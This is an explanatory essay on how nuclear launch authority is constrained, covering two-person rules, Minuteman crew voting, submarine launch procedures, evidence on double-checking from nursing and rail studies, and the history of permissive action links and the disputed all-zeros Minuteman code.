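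In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. He could not have learned this from any of the codes in his safe. The Air Force discharged him in 1975.

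## Requiring two people and several crews to act

If Harold Hering had finished his training, he would have shared a launch center with a second officer, and neither could have fired a missile alone. But the second officer would have known no more than Hering about the president's state of mind.

Official documents call the two-person rule the "two-person concept." It applies to mechanics, code couriers and guards as well as the officers who turn the keys. For land-based missiles, the Air Force adds a vote among several crews.

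### What the second person must be able to notice

The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is meant to ensure that no lone person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The Department of the Air Force (2020) requires more of the second person. Under its rules, two people make a team only if both have passed a reliability screening, completed the safety training, know the safety requirements of the task, have orders to perform it and can promptly detect a wrong or unauthorized act. A guard who watches a technician without understanding the work therefore can't serve as the second person.

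This last requirement seems to have come later than the others. In *Two-Person Control*, a history for Sandia National Laboratories, Pedersen (2017) found it in Air Force instructions that go back to at least 1993, but not in a 1979 Navy-sponsored report, which called only for a "two-man rule".

The team works in what the Air Force calls a no-lone zone. Signs mark the zone at its inner entrance but never on the outside, presumably because outside signs would show an intruder where to go. Anyone who finds that a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon must report a violation, even if that person touched nothing. A technician may use a lavatory inside the zone alone, because nobody can reach the weapon from there. The team may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but not for a war exercise.

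Locks can sometimes replace the second person. When technicians have taken the critical components out of a launch center, one qualified person may watch the door alone if two combination locks secure it and nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the technicians also put a numbered seal on the door and check the number with someone off the site, both when they attach the seal and when they break it.

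The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) likewise forbid any person or courier team from holding, at one time, a set of codes and devices that would reveal how to launch a missile. Two qualified people inspect the seals on the launch equipment at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew stays on. Before a simulated launch, another pair must go to the silo and confirm that the maintenance team has disconnected the wiring that would ignite the first stage. Neither of them may have belonged to the maintenance team, since people who did a job together could easily overlook the same mistake.

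### Where the rule came from

Banks and shippers used versions of the two-person rule long before the military applied it to nuclear weapons. In 1855, a British railway company was carrying gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris in safes with two locks that needed different keys. The company kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train, but thieves still opened one. According to Pedersen, a company employee gave them a wax impression of one key, and they took an impression of the other key, which a second employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

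In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever anyone opened or closed a vault, and that a bank never keep a key to a box it had rented out. The committee worried mainly about lawsuits from customers who claimed that someone had emptied their boxes. In 1914, an Illinois safe deposit company told a court that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, one held by the customer and the other by the company.

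Pedersen found no document on two-person control of nuclear weapons from before June 1962, when John F. Kennedy issued a memorandum on coded locks for weapons in NATO. An attached paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed "an individual psychotic" among the dangers. Pedersen theorizes that other industries copied the banks, but he has no documents from between 1914 and 1962. The nuclear rule may well be older than the memorandum, because the Department of Defense dates its surety standards to 1960.

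Requiring two people makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal, but the banks' experience also showed that thieves can coerce everyone whose consent they need. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport learned from an insider which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. They poured a flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland held the families of two bank officials hostage until the officials opened the vault.

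### Screening the people

Nuclear forces try to reduce the risk from insiders by choosing personnel carefully. The American scheme was long known as the Personnel Reliability Program, and a 2024 Air Force manual quoted by Inside Defense uses the newer name Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. Candidates undergo screening and a background investigation. Evaluation continues for as long as they hold the job, and their supervisors must report anything relevant they learn, according to The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable*. The military applies similar criteria to people who handle chemical weapons: mental and emotional stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training.

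Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing in Wyoming, that the program removes both people who might try to launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The screening thus serves both halves of the always/never rule. The second purpose gets less attention, but it means that the officers in the launch centers are probably less inclined to refuse an order than a random group of Americans.

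Screening does little against coercion, because even a perfectly reliable officer may have a family someone could threaten. Pedersen notes that employers have looked for honesty and a clean financial record since the nineteenth century, but that the early documents contain no questions about whether an employee has such a family.

### Two officers in a launch center

In a Minuteman launch center, each officer can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the sealed authenticators. Both officers must authenticate the order before either begins to unlock or launch the missiles. The National Park Service explains that at Delta One, a center in South Dakota that is now a museum, the two key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. Wiese describes a later arrangement in which the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which takes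 all four of their hands.

The rule allows one officer at a time to sleep, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if, for example, the authenticator safe is open, someone may have compromised a code, or the blast door is unsecured. Both must also be awake and able to do so when visitors are in the room, with some exceptions.

Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that crews had slept on duty for years while the rule still forbade it, and that the Air Force tolerated this. Strategic Air Command then decided to permit naps because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would have to serve more often. To compensate, it changed the equipment in 1977 so that the launch centers no longer held the code that enabled the missiles. Crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order, so an officer whose partner was asleep would no longer have everything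 needed to launch.

### Consent on a submarine

A missile submarine has no neighboring crew to cast a second vote, so the Navy requires several officers on the same boat to take part in a launch. The captain and the executive officer open the double safe together. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

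In an older account, a 1987 Brookings Institution study that Pedersen summarizes, even more people took part. The whole crew heard an announcement that a launch order had arrived, and two teams of officers then verified it. Neither team included the captain, the navigator or the weapons officers, so the people who judged the order were separate from those who would fire the missiles. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the launch keys and handed them over only after the teams had finished.

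The Navy relied on these numbers in the 1980s, when its submarine missiles had no coded locks. But everyone aboard serves under one captain and gets outside news through the same few radio links, so their judgments are less independent than one might expect from so many people.

### How many refusals would stop a launch

Five crews of two officers each serve a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. A crew can vote to launch any number of missiles in its own squadron, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Crews who refused in one squadron would therefore not prevent a launch by another squadron.

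Knight-Boyle concludes that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused. This is possible if the six fill three crews, because the other two crews can cast the two votes needed. But four officers could stop the launch if each refused in a different crew. A willing officer can't work both positions, so only one crew would be able to vote.

There are 210 ways to pick six refusers from ten officers, and only ten of those ways leave two crews intact.

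| Officers who refuse, out of ten | Share of arrangements that leave fewer than two crews able to vote |
|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 0% |
| Four | 38% |
| Five | 76% |
| Six | 95% |
| Seven or more | 100% |

Knight-Boyle's six is the largest number of officers who could refuse without preventing a launch, and only if the refusals fell in the most favorable arrangement. If six officers refused at random, the squadron's crews would almost always fall short of two votes.

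If ground crews refused to launch, an airborne command post could also fire the missiles without them. The National Park Service notes that such an aircraft can also supply the second vote. Normally the ground crews keep the aircraft locked out. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that crews must send the missiles a message every six hours. If nobody answers the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles begin checking for commands from an aircraft, but someone must still send a valid command to launch them. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, pointed out in 2020 that no command post was in the air to send one, and that any other launch center could answer the prompt. In a serious crisis, though, the aircraft would probably be flying.

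### What a single vote does

The U.S. Air Force's safety rules suggest that one crew's command could launch a missile after a delay, although an officer told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves." The rules require a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, which gives other centers time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it by sending the missile a command to disregard it. The timer would make little sense if one vote could never launch a missile.

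The public rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out, but other parts of them are consistent with a single center then being able to launch. Personnel must lock a missile in a safe position if one center could send it a launch command and no other center could monitor and inhibit it. When only one center in a squadron can monitor and inhibit the missiles, the Air Force normally removes the launch codes from that center's equipment and leaves only the code for inhibiting. These precautions would be less important if a single center could never launch. The timer is probably meant to let the last surviving center carry out a valid order after an attack has destroyed the others.

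A rogue crew would still lack the unlock code, and the other crews must begin to inhibit as soon as they see an unauthorized command. The timer matters more when the order is valid and most crews refuse. If four crews do nothing and the fifth votes to launch, the launch may only be delayed by half an hour. In a surprise attack, that delay could have the same effect as blocking the launch, since a missile from Russia takes about as long to arrive. Otherwise, the crews that refuse would probably have to actively inhibit the launch, and Wiese reports that several centers acting together can override one that inhibits. Public sources do not explain what happens if most of the centers inhibit and one votes to launch.

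### Which mistake the votes favor

Suppose that each crew independently fails to vote with probability *q*, whether because it refuses, misses the message or has broken equipment. The squadron falls short of two votes if all five crews fail, which has probability q⁵, or if exactly four fail, which has probability 5(1 − q)q⁴. The total is

q⁵ + 5(1 − q)q⁴.

If each crew has a 20 percent chance of failing (q = 0.2), the squadron has only a 0.7 percent chance of falling short. That rises to 19 percent at q = 0.5 and reaches 50 percent when q is about 0.69. If a single vote does take effect after the delay, the launch is blocked for good only if every crew fails. The first term gives that probability, which is about 3 percent at q = 0.5.

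If each crew independently has a probability *p* of voting when it should not, the chance that at least two of the five do so is roughly 10p² when *p* is small. This ignores the unlock code and the other crews' power to inhibit a launch. With a 1 percent chance per crew, at least two crews would wrongly vote to launch about once in 1,000 attempts. If crews fail to act on valid orders equally often, a valid order would fail to receive two votes only about once in 20 million attempts. Requiring two votes out of five therefore strongly favors "always", and the designers relied on the codes and the inhibit commands for much of the protection against a wrongful launch.

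The result changes if the calculation starts with officers instead of crews. A crew votes only if both members agree, so at least four officers must act wrongly to produce two wrongful votes, and at least four must refuse to leave the squadron short of two votes. But there are ten ways to choose two complete crews, and 80 ways to choose one officer from each of four crews. If every officer independently has a 1 percent chance of making either mistake, two wrongful votes occur about once in ten million attempts, and a valid order fails to get two votes about once in 1.3 million. The system now leans toward "never", because a valid order is about eight times as likely to fail as two wrongful votes are to occur.

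The first calculation assumes that the two officers in a crew always make the same decision, and the second assumes that they decide independently. Real crews are somewhere between the two. The officers train together, read the same message and compare it with the same card, and Blair estimates that they could finish the launch checklist in a little more than a minute. The second officer adds much less protection if he or she goes along with the first.

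## Whether a second person catches errors

The protection a second person adds depends largely on how often the two people make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each errs once in 1,000 tasks. If their errors are independent, both err on the same task once in a million. But if a tenth of each person's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a misprinted checklist or a bad habit learned from the same instructor, they err together about once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times as often.

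In general, if each person errs with probability *q* and a fraction *β* of those errors has a shared cause, both err with probability

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If each person fails once in 1,000 times (q = 0.001) and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), shared causes account for more than 99 percent of joint failures. Adding people exposed to the same cause would therefore help very little, but cutting the shared fraction to a hundredth would lower the joint failure rate to about one in 91,000.

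There seems to be no public estimate of β for missile crews. The closest measurements come from hospitals, where nurses check each other's work thousands of times a day and observers can count the mistakes.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the other details without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose.

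Double-checking of medication spread long before anyone had good evidence for it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three of them reported whether the checks were independent.

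In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a pediatric hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses primed each other for 92.5 percent of these and checked independently for only 36, or 1 percent. The mandatory checks had no significant effect on the number or seriousness of errors.

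Nurses also asked for a second check on 416 doses that did not require one, and the odds of an error on these were 29 percent lower. Perhaps they asked when they had a specific doubt, which would give the second nurse something to look for. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so other differences between the doses could explain the result.

The study included only 36 independent checks among the mandatory ones, too few to show whether independence works. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested this in a randomized simulation with 82 nurses. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes independently as a pair. There were 640 chances to catch an error.

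| Nurses | Caught by a single check | Caught by an independent double check | Expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years of experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The last column is calculated rather than measured in the trial. It is the square of the share of errors that one nurse misses, and it assumes that both nurses have similar experience. Overall, adding a second nurse brought about half the improvement expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. Most of that improvement was among experienced nurses. Less experienced nurses did not improve, and their lower score with a double check could easily be due to chance.

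Part of the shortfall seems to come from social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they knew someone else would check after them. Some errors are also hard to see, so two nurses who check carefully and independently will still miss many of the same ones.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites Leah Konwinski and colleagues' 2024 study of an American pediatric intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months, and errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase.

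The case for keeping the checks rests partly on older experiments. ECRI's *Independent double checks* lists one from 2001 in which independent checkers caught 95 percent of the errors planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders. That rate alone doesn't show how many errors a single careful checker would have caught.

Nurses often skip or weaken the second check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that the causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low. A launch center always has a second officer on duty, but crews spend their careers on drills and tests and could easily come to believe that nothing will go wrong.

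### Trains, factories and automatic systems

Evidence from other fields is no more encouraging. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies outside health care. The studies covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual searches, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

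Keeping the two people apart seems to help. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyze a situation. A missile crew is doing a matching task when it compares the code in an order with the code from its safe. Judging whether the order makes sense is much more like analysis, so a second officer may be less reliable at it.

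The value of a second check also depends on whether anyone will find out who missed an error. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored an automatic system for failures while doing other tasks. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the team did better. So an organization that records only whether a crew passed a test may be weakening the second check.

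These experiments mostly concern honest mistakes, and none of them measured whether a second person deters deliberate wrongdoing. A second person may do so just by being present, even if he or she is mediocre at catching errors.

### Two rules adopted after one person acted alone

On January 13, 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill with a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer later said he had heard only the phrase. He chose the live alert instead of the test and clicked yes when the software asked him to confirm.

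The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that other officers in the room had understood it was a drill. Requiring a second person's consent would probably have stopped this alert, because only one man had misunderstood. The software's confirmation prompt was a poor substitute because it went to the man who was already mistaken. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one, almost as long as the warning center took in 1971. It then began requiring two people for both tests and live missile alerts.

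The cockpit rule that followed the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 had a weaker basis. On March 24, 2015, the copilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door while the captain was out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out, and the strengthened door prevented the captain from getting back in.

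Within days, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two authorized people be in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. In 2016, the agency let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it in 2017. They argued that the rule kept the cockpit door open longer and gave more people access.

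A flight attendant would usually fail the US Air Force's test for a second person, because an attendant may not recognize a dangerous autopilot setting in time. Lubitz began the descent by selecting a lower altitude on the autopilot. An attendant could still have opened the door for the captain, and might have made Lubitz hesitate. Pilots crash deliberately so rarely that no one could tell whether the rule worked by comparing a few years with it to a few years without it.

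### When someone threatens both people

Robbers can deliberately make both people fail for the same reason. The Brink's-Mat and Northern Bank robberies, which open Pedersen's history, involved different mixtures of collusion and coercion.

The insider at Brink's-Mat could not open the vault, but he told the robbers which two guards could. He also gave the robbers a key to the front door and information about the alarm. Neither guard was a willing participant, but one employee's help was enough for the robbers to leave with three tons of gold.

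On December 20, 2004, Chris Ward and his supervisor went to work at the Northern Bank as usual while a gang held their families hostage. They did not know how their families were. After their colleagues left at six, they let the gang in and spent two hours helping it remove £26.5 million. A court later found Ward not guilty of conspiring in the robbery. If both men acted under threat, as the verdict suggests, screening them for honesty would not have prevented the theft.

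A third keyholder would have forced the gang to seize another household, making the robbery harder and more likely to be noticed, but the gang had already seized two. In the formula, coercion pushes β toward 1. Keeping the keyholders' names secret may help more than adding another keyholder, since the robbers in both cases knew whom to threaten.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

After September 11, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons. An added guard may be working for the attackers and defeat all the others (common-mode error). Guards who count on their colleagues may be less alert (social shirking). People who feel well protected may take more risks, which can cancel out the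 safety the extra guards provided (overcompensation).

The nurses' results fit the second reason well. The Germanwings door is an example of a related danger, in which a safeguard against one threat makes another worse.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as if they don't affect one another, but objects that Sagan assumed the size of these effects. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The results below assume that the guards succeed or fail independently and that one success is enough.

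| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under both assumptions, two guards stop more attacks than one, and the results differ sharply only for larger groups. A second guard would add nothing if sharing the job cut each guard's effectiveness from 75 to 50 percent, because two guards who each stop 50 percent of attacks together stop 75 percent. Bunn points out that there are no public data on how large this loss is. He thinks his assumption is more plausible because so many facilities use large guard forces.

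Bunn also describes ways that having more guards can help. A small force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might make each of them more willing to fight. Bunn proposes using mock attacks to measure how performance changes with the size of the force.

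In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) goes further and considers redundancy as Sagan discusses it to have little relevance to nuclear security. That seems too dismissive, because sharing a task often weakens people's attention in experiments. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supports two of Sagan's three reasons. Common-mode errors made the simulated system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient, but overcompensation did not cause it to backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how strong the effects are among real guards.

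### The submarine B-59

The most famous story of a second person preventing nuclear use comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. In the popular version, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo. The rules required three officers to agree. The political officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.

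The evidence for this is thin. The main witness is Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard, whose account became widely known only about forty years later. According to Orlov, Savitsky furiously ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov describes a conversation rather than a formal vote that one man blocked. Veterans of other submarines in the group have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the boat had surfaced and American aircraft were firing close to it.

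Arkhipov's presence quite possibly mattered, but the story is poor evidence that a three-person rule prevented a launch. If Orlov's account is right, it probably helped that Arkhipov was a senior officer of the brigade who did not owe his place aboard to Savitsky. He could disagree more easily than a junior member of the crew. The two officers in a Minuteman launch center, by contrast, are a commander and a deputy.

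## Locking weapons with codes: permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without a code. A headquarters hundreds of miles away can hold the code, so a PAL can require the consent of someone far from the weapon, whereas everyone whose consent mattered on B-59 was aboard the submarine. The lock also guards against people who would ignore a two-person rule, such as thieves or invading soldiers. The United States first ordered PALs for weapons it had placed within reach of its allies.

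### One sentry on a runway

In 1960, aircraft of several NATO countries stood on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard. American soldiers had custody of the bombs, but the guard could be a single young sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, asked one such sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without authorization. The sentry wasn't sure. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

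Agnew was advising Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries late that year. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records their findings. In 1958, Pentagon officials had assured Congress that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. In January 1960, NATO's military commander decided to put complete weapons on allied aircraft and missiles that were on alert, and nobody told the committee. American law forbade any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon, and the members seriously doubted that the new arrangement was legal. Their recommendations included a PAL on every weapon in NATO Europe.

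The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later credited Agnew with suggesting an electronic device to protect the weapons against foreign seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt". Americans would keep the master control. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were already working on locks. Sandia's *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates the PAL to 1960.

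### Kennedy's order

The committee's report reached the White House just as John F. Kennedy took office. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the government to installing locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces.

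Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had set out four aims in an attached paper, in order of increasing technical difficulty. A lock could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably be decisive against the lone individual and would deter the troops. It could not fully achieve the last aim, because a thief with enough time might get around the lock. Making a stolen weapon useless would require a design that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with it.

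He gave Kennedy five options.

| Weapons to be locked | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| The same, plus weapons for US forces in NATO, except US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
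| The same, plus US systems in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last and most expensive option. More than half of its cost, $13.2 million, was for weapons held by American forces.

Senior generals took the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted the American military, and they were not entirely wrong. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, argues that they misread it, because the real concerns were the host countries and the risk that Soviet-bloc troops would overrun the bases. Those concerns clearly came first, but Wiesner's third aim explicitly included "our own" forces, and Kennedy could have locked only the allies' weapons for less than half the money.

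### Resistance from the military and from Congress

Even Holifield thought the order went too far. In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that locks on American ships could cause needless delay. Lemnitzer agreed. He accepted that the locks were useful in some places, but he feared that the United States could in effect disarm itself if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code and American troops could not use their weapons.

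His worry about communications was reasonable, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Wiesner had already answered the objection by arguing that the locks needed no better communications than a "go" order did, and that in an emergency the government could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon. That would preserve readiness but give up most of the added control.

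Permissive action links were designed to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, but they also made it easier to deploy the weapons more widely. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the generals came to accept the locks because they could then place short-range weapons near the front with less risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

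In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the project ahead of others, but installation was slower than Wiesner had hoped. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

### From combination locks to 12-digit codes

The first locks were stopgaps. On bombs that engineers could not easily modify, a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for a plug that the weapon needed to arm. Crews were to keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in safes that would destroy their contents if someone broke in. Wiesner had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire near the front line.

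Later designs moved the lock inside the weapon and made it electronic. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver call this change an evolution in their history, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987). Public descriptions group the locks into lettered categories.

| Lock | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination | Three numbers, later five | Two people could each know part of the five-number version |
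| Category A | Four digits | An electromechanical switch that crews set with a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | Code entry through a cable, for example from a cockpit |
| Category C | Six digits | A limit on wrong tries |
| Category D | Six digits | Several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

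Suppose a lock has a random six-digit code and allows ten tries. (The real limit is secret.) There are a million possible codes, so ten different guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right one. The chance would be 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code and 1 in 100 billion for a 12-digit code. The limit matters as much as the length, because a longer code would only delay someone who had unlimited tries.

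Making the locks more convenient to use can weaken this protection. A declassified list describes a Category D switch with six unlock codes, any of which would let the weapon arm. Having several codes lets commanders release one group of weapons and keep the others locked. If all six work on the same weapon, the chance of finding a valid code in ten guesses rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 16,700.

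A limit on tries could also disable a weapon that the president had ordered used. Typing errors are unlikely to cause this. If a soldier mistypes the code 5 percent of the time and each error is independent, all ten tries would fail about once in ten trillion sets of ten. But if headquarters has sent the wrong code, every try will fail even if the soldier types it correctly. Distributing codes reliably therefore does more than allowing extra tries to ensure that a weapon always works when its use is ordered.

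Changing codes used to take a lot of work at each weapon. A code management system that came into full use in 2001 let teams recode locks faster while keeping the new codes secret. Crews still have to visit Minuteman missiles to change their launch codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they do this every year and that the work can take up to 20 hours at one silo. A squadron of 50 missiles could therefore take up to 1,000 hours a year, with extra guards at each open site.

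### Locks and safety devices

A PAL keeps unauthorized people from using a weapon. Separate parts, the stronglinks and weaklinks, keep the weapon from exploding in a crash or fire. PALs are easy to confuse with these parts because both respond to a particular input and both can stop a weapon from arming.

The pattern that operates a stronglink doesn't need to be secret, because it only has to differ from any electrical signal that lightning, fire or damaged wiring might produce. Bellovin describes a 24-bit pattern that is unclassified. A PAL code, by contrast, stops protecting the weapon once the wrong person knows it. A weapon can have one kind of protection without the other, and some early weapons had coded locks but lacked modern safeguards against fire and lightning.

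The Department of Defense lists two further devices that serve Wiesner's fourth aim, making a stolen weapon useless. One lets a person disable essential parts of a weapon without an explosion. The other senses an attempt to reach those parts and automatically damages or destroys them. Some weapons have neither device.

### Who holds the code, and where the lock sits

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the officer guarding the weapon has it, the weapon is as ready as it would be without a lock, and the lock still stops a foreign pilot or a thief, but not that officer. If a distant headquarters has the code, it can restrain the whole unit, but the unit cannot use its weapons if the headquarters or its radio is lost.

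A compromise is to keep the codes near the weapons in a form that nobody there can read. Bellovin reports that air bases store encrypted PAL codes, and suggests that the launch order could carry the decryption key. Only a short key, rather than a long list of codes, would then have to get through in wartime.

Commanders must also choose when to release a code. Early release gives the unit time to prepare and protects it against a later loss of communications, but the lock no longer restrains anyone who has the code. War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes nuclear use, but considers unauthorized launch a greater danger after a first limited strike. A unit given a code for one strike could make another, unless each code unlocks only a few weapons.

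The lock can be on the warhead or on the equipment that launches it. A lock on the warhead protects it wherever it goes, which suits bombs and artillery shells that travel by truck and sit in bunkers. A lock on the launch equipment stops a crew from firing but doesn't protect a warhead that someone has removed. This matters less for a missile inside a silo or a submarine, where removing the warhead is slow and conspicuous. According to the Department of Defense, crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers all need a code that arrives with the launch order.

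### Eight zeros on the Minuteman panel

Minuteman crews apparently didn't need a code for about fifteen years. Kennedy's 1962 order for locks covered only weapons in NATO commands. The popular story is therefore wrong to say that he ordered locks on the Minuteman missiles, which the generals then defied by setting every code to 00000000. In August 1963, the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on PALs for those missiles, according to an archive's summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

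Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that until 1977, a panel in each launch center had to show eight zeros before the crew could unlock its missiles. Every crew knew this, and confirming the setting was a step on the launch checklist.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

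Blair answered in 2015 by citing the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight dials and directs crews to leave them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch to unlock the missiles but no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition adds one, and Blair found no mention of unlock codes in any earlier edition. An official history of Strategic Air Command confirms that the launch centers held the "launch enable code" until the command removed it in 1977. Blair also noted that the Air Force had sent Congress a picture of the newer panel without mentioning that it replaced an older one.

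This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point. Before 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock the missiles, and the dials were set to zeros. The official history confirms what the crew had, independently of Blair's memory, and the 1973 manual confirms the dial setting. His claim that the dials also stayed at zeros during a launch rests on his own recollection and on the absence of any step for changing them.

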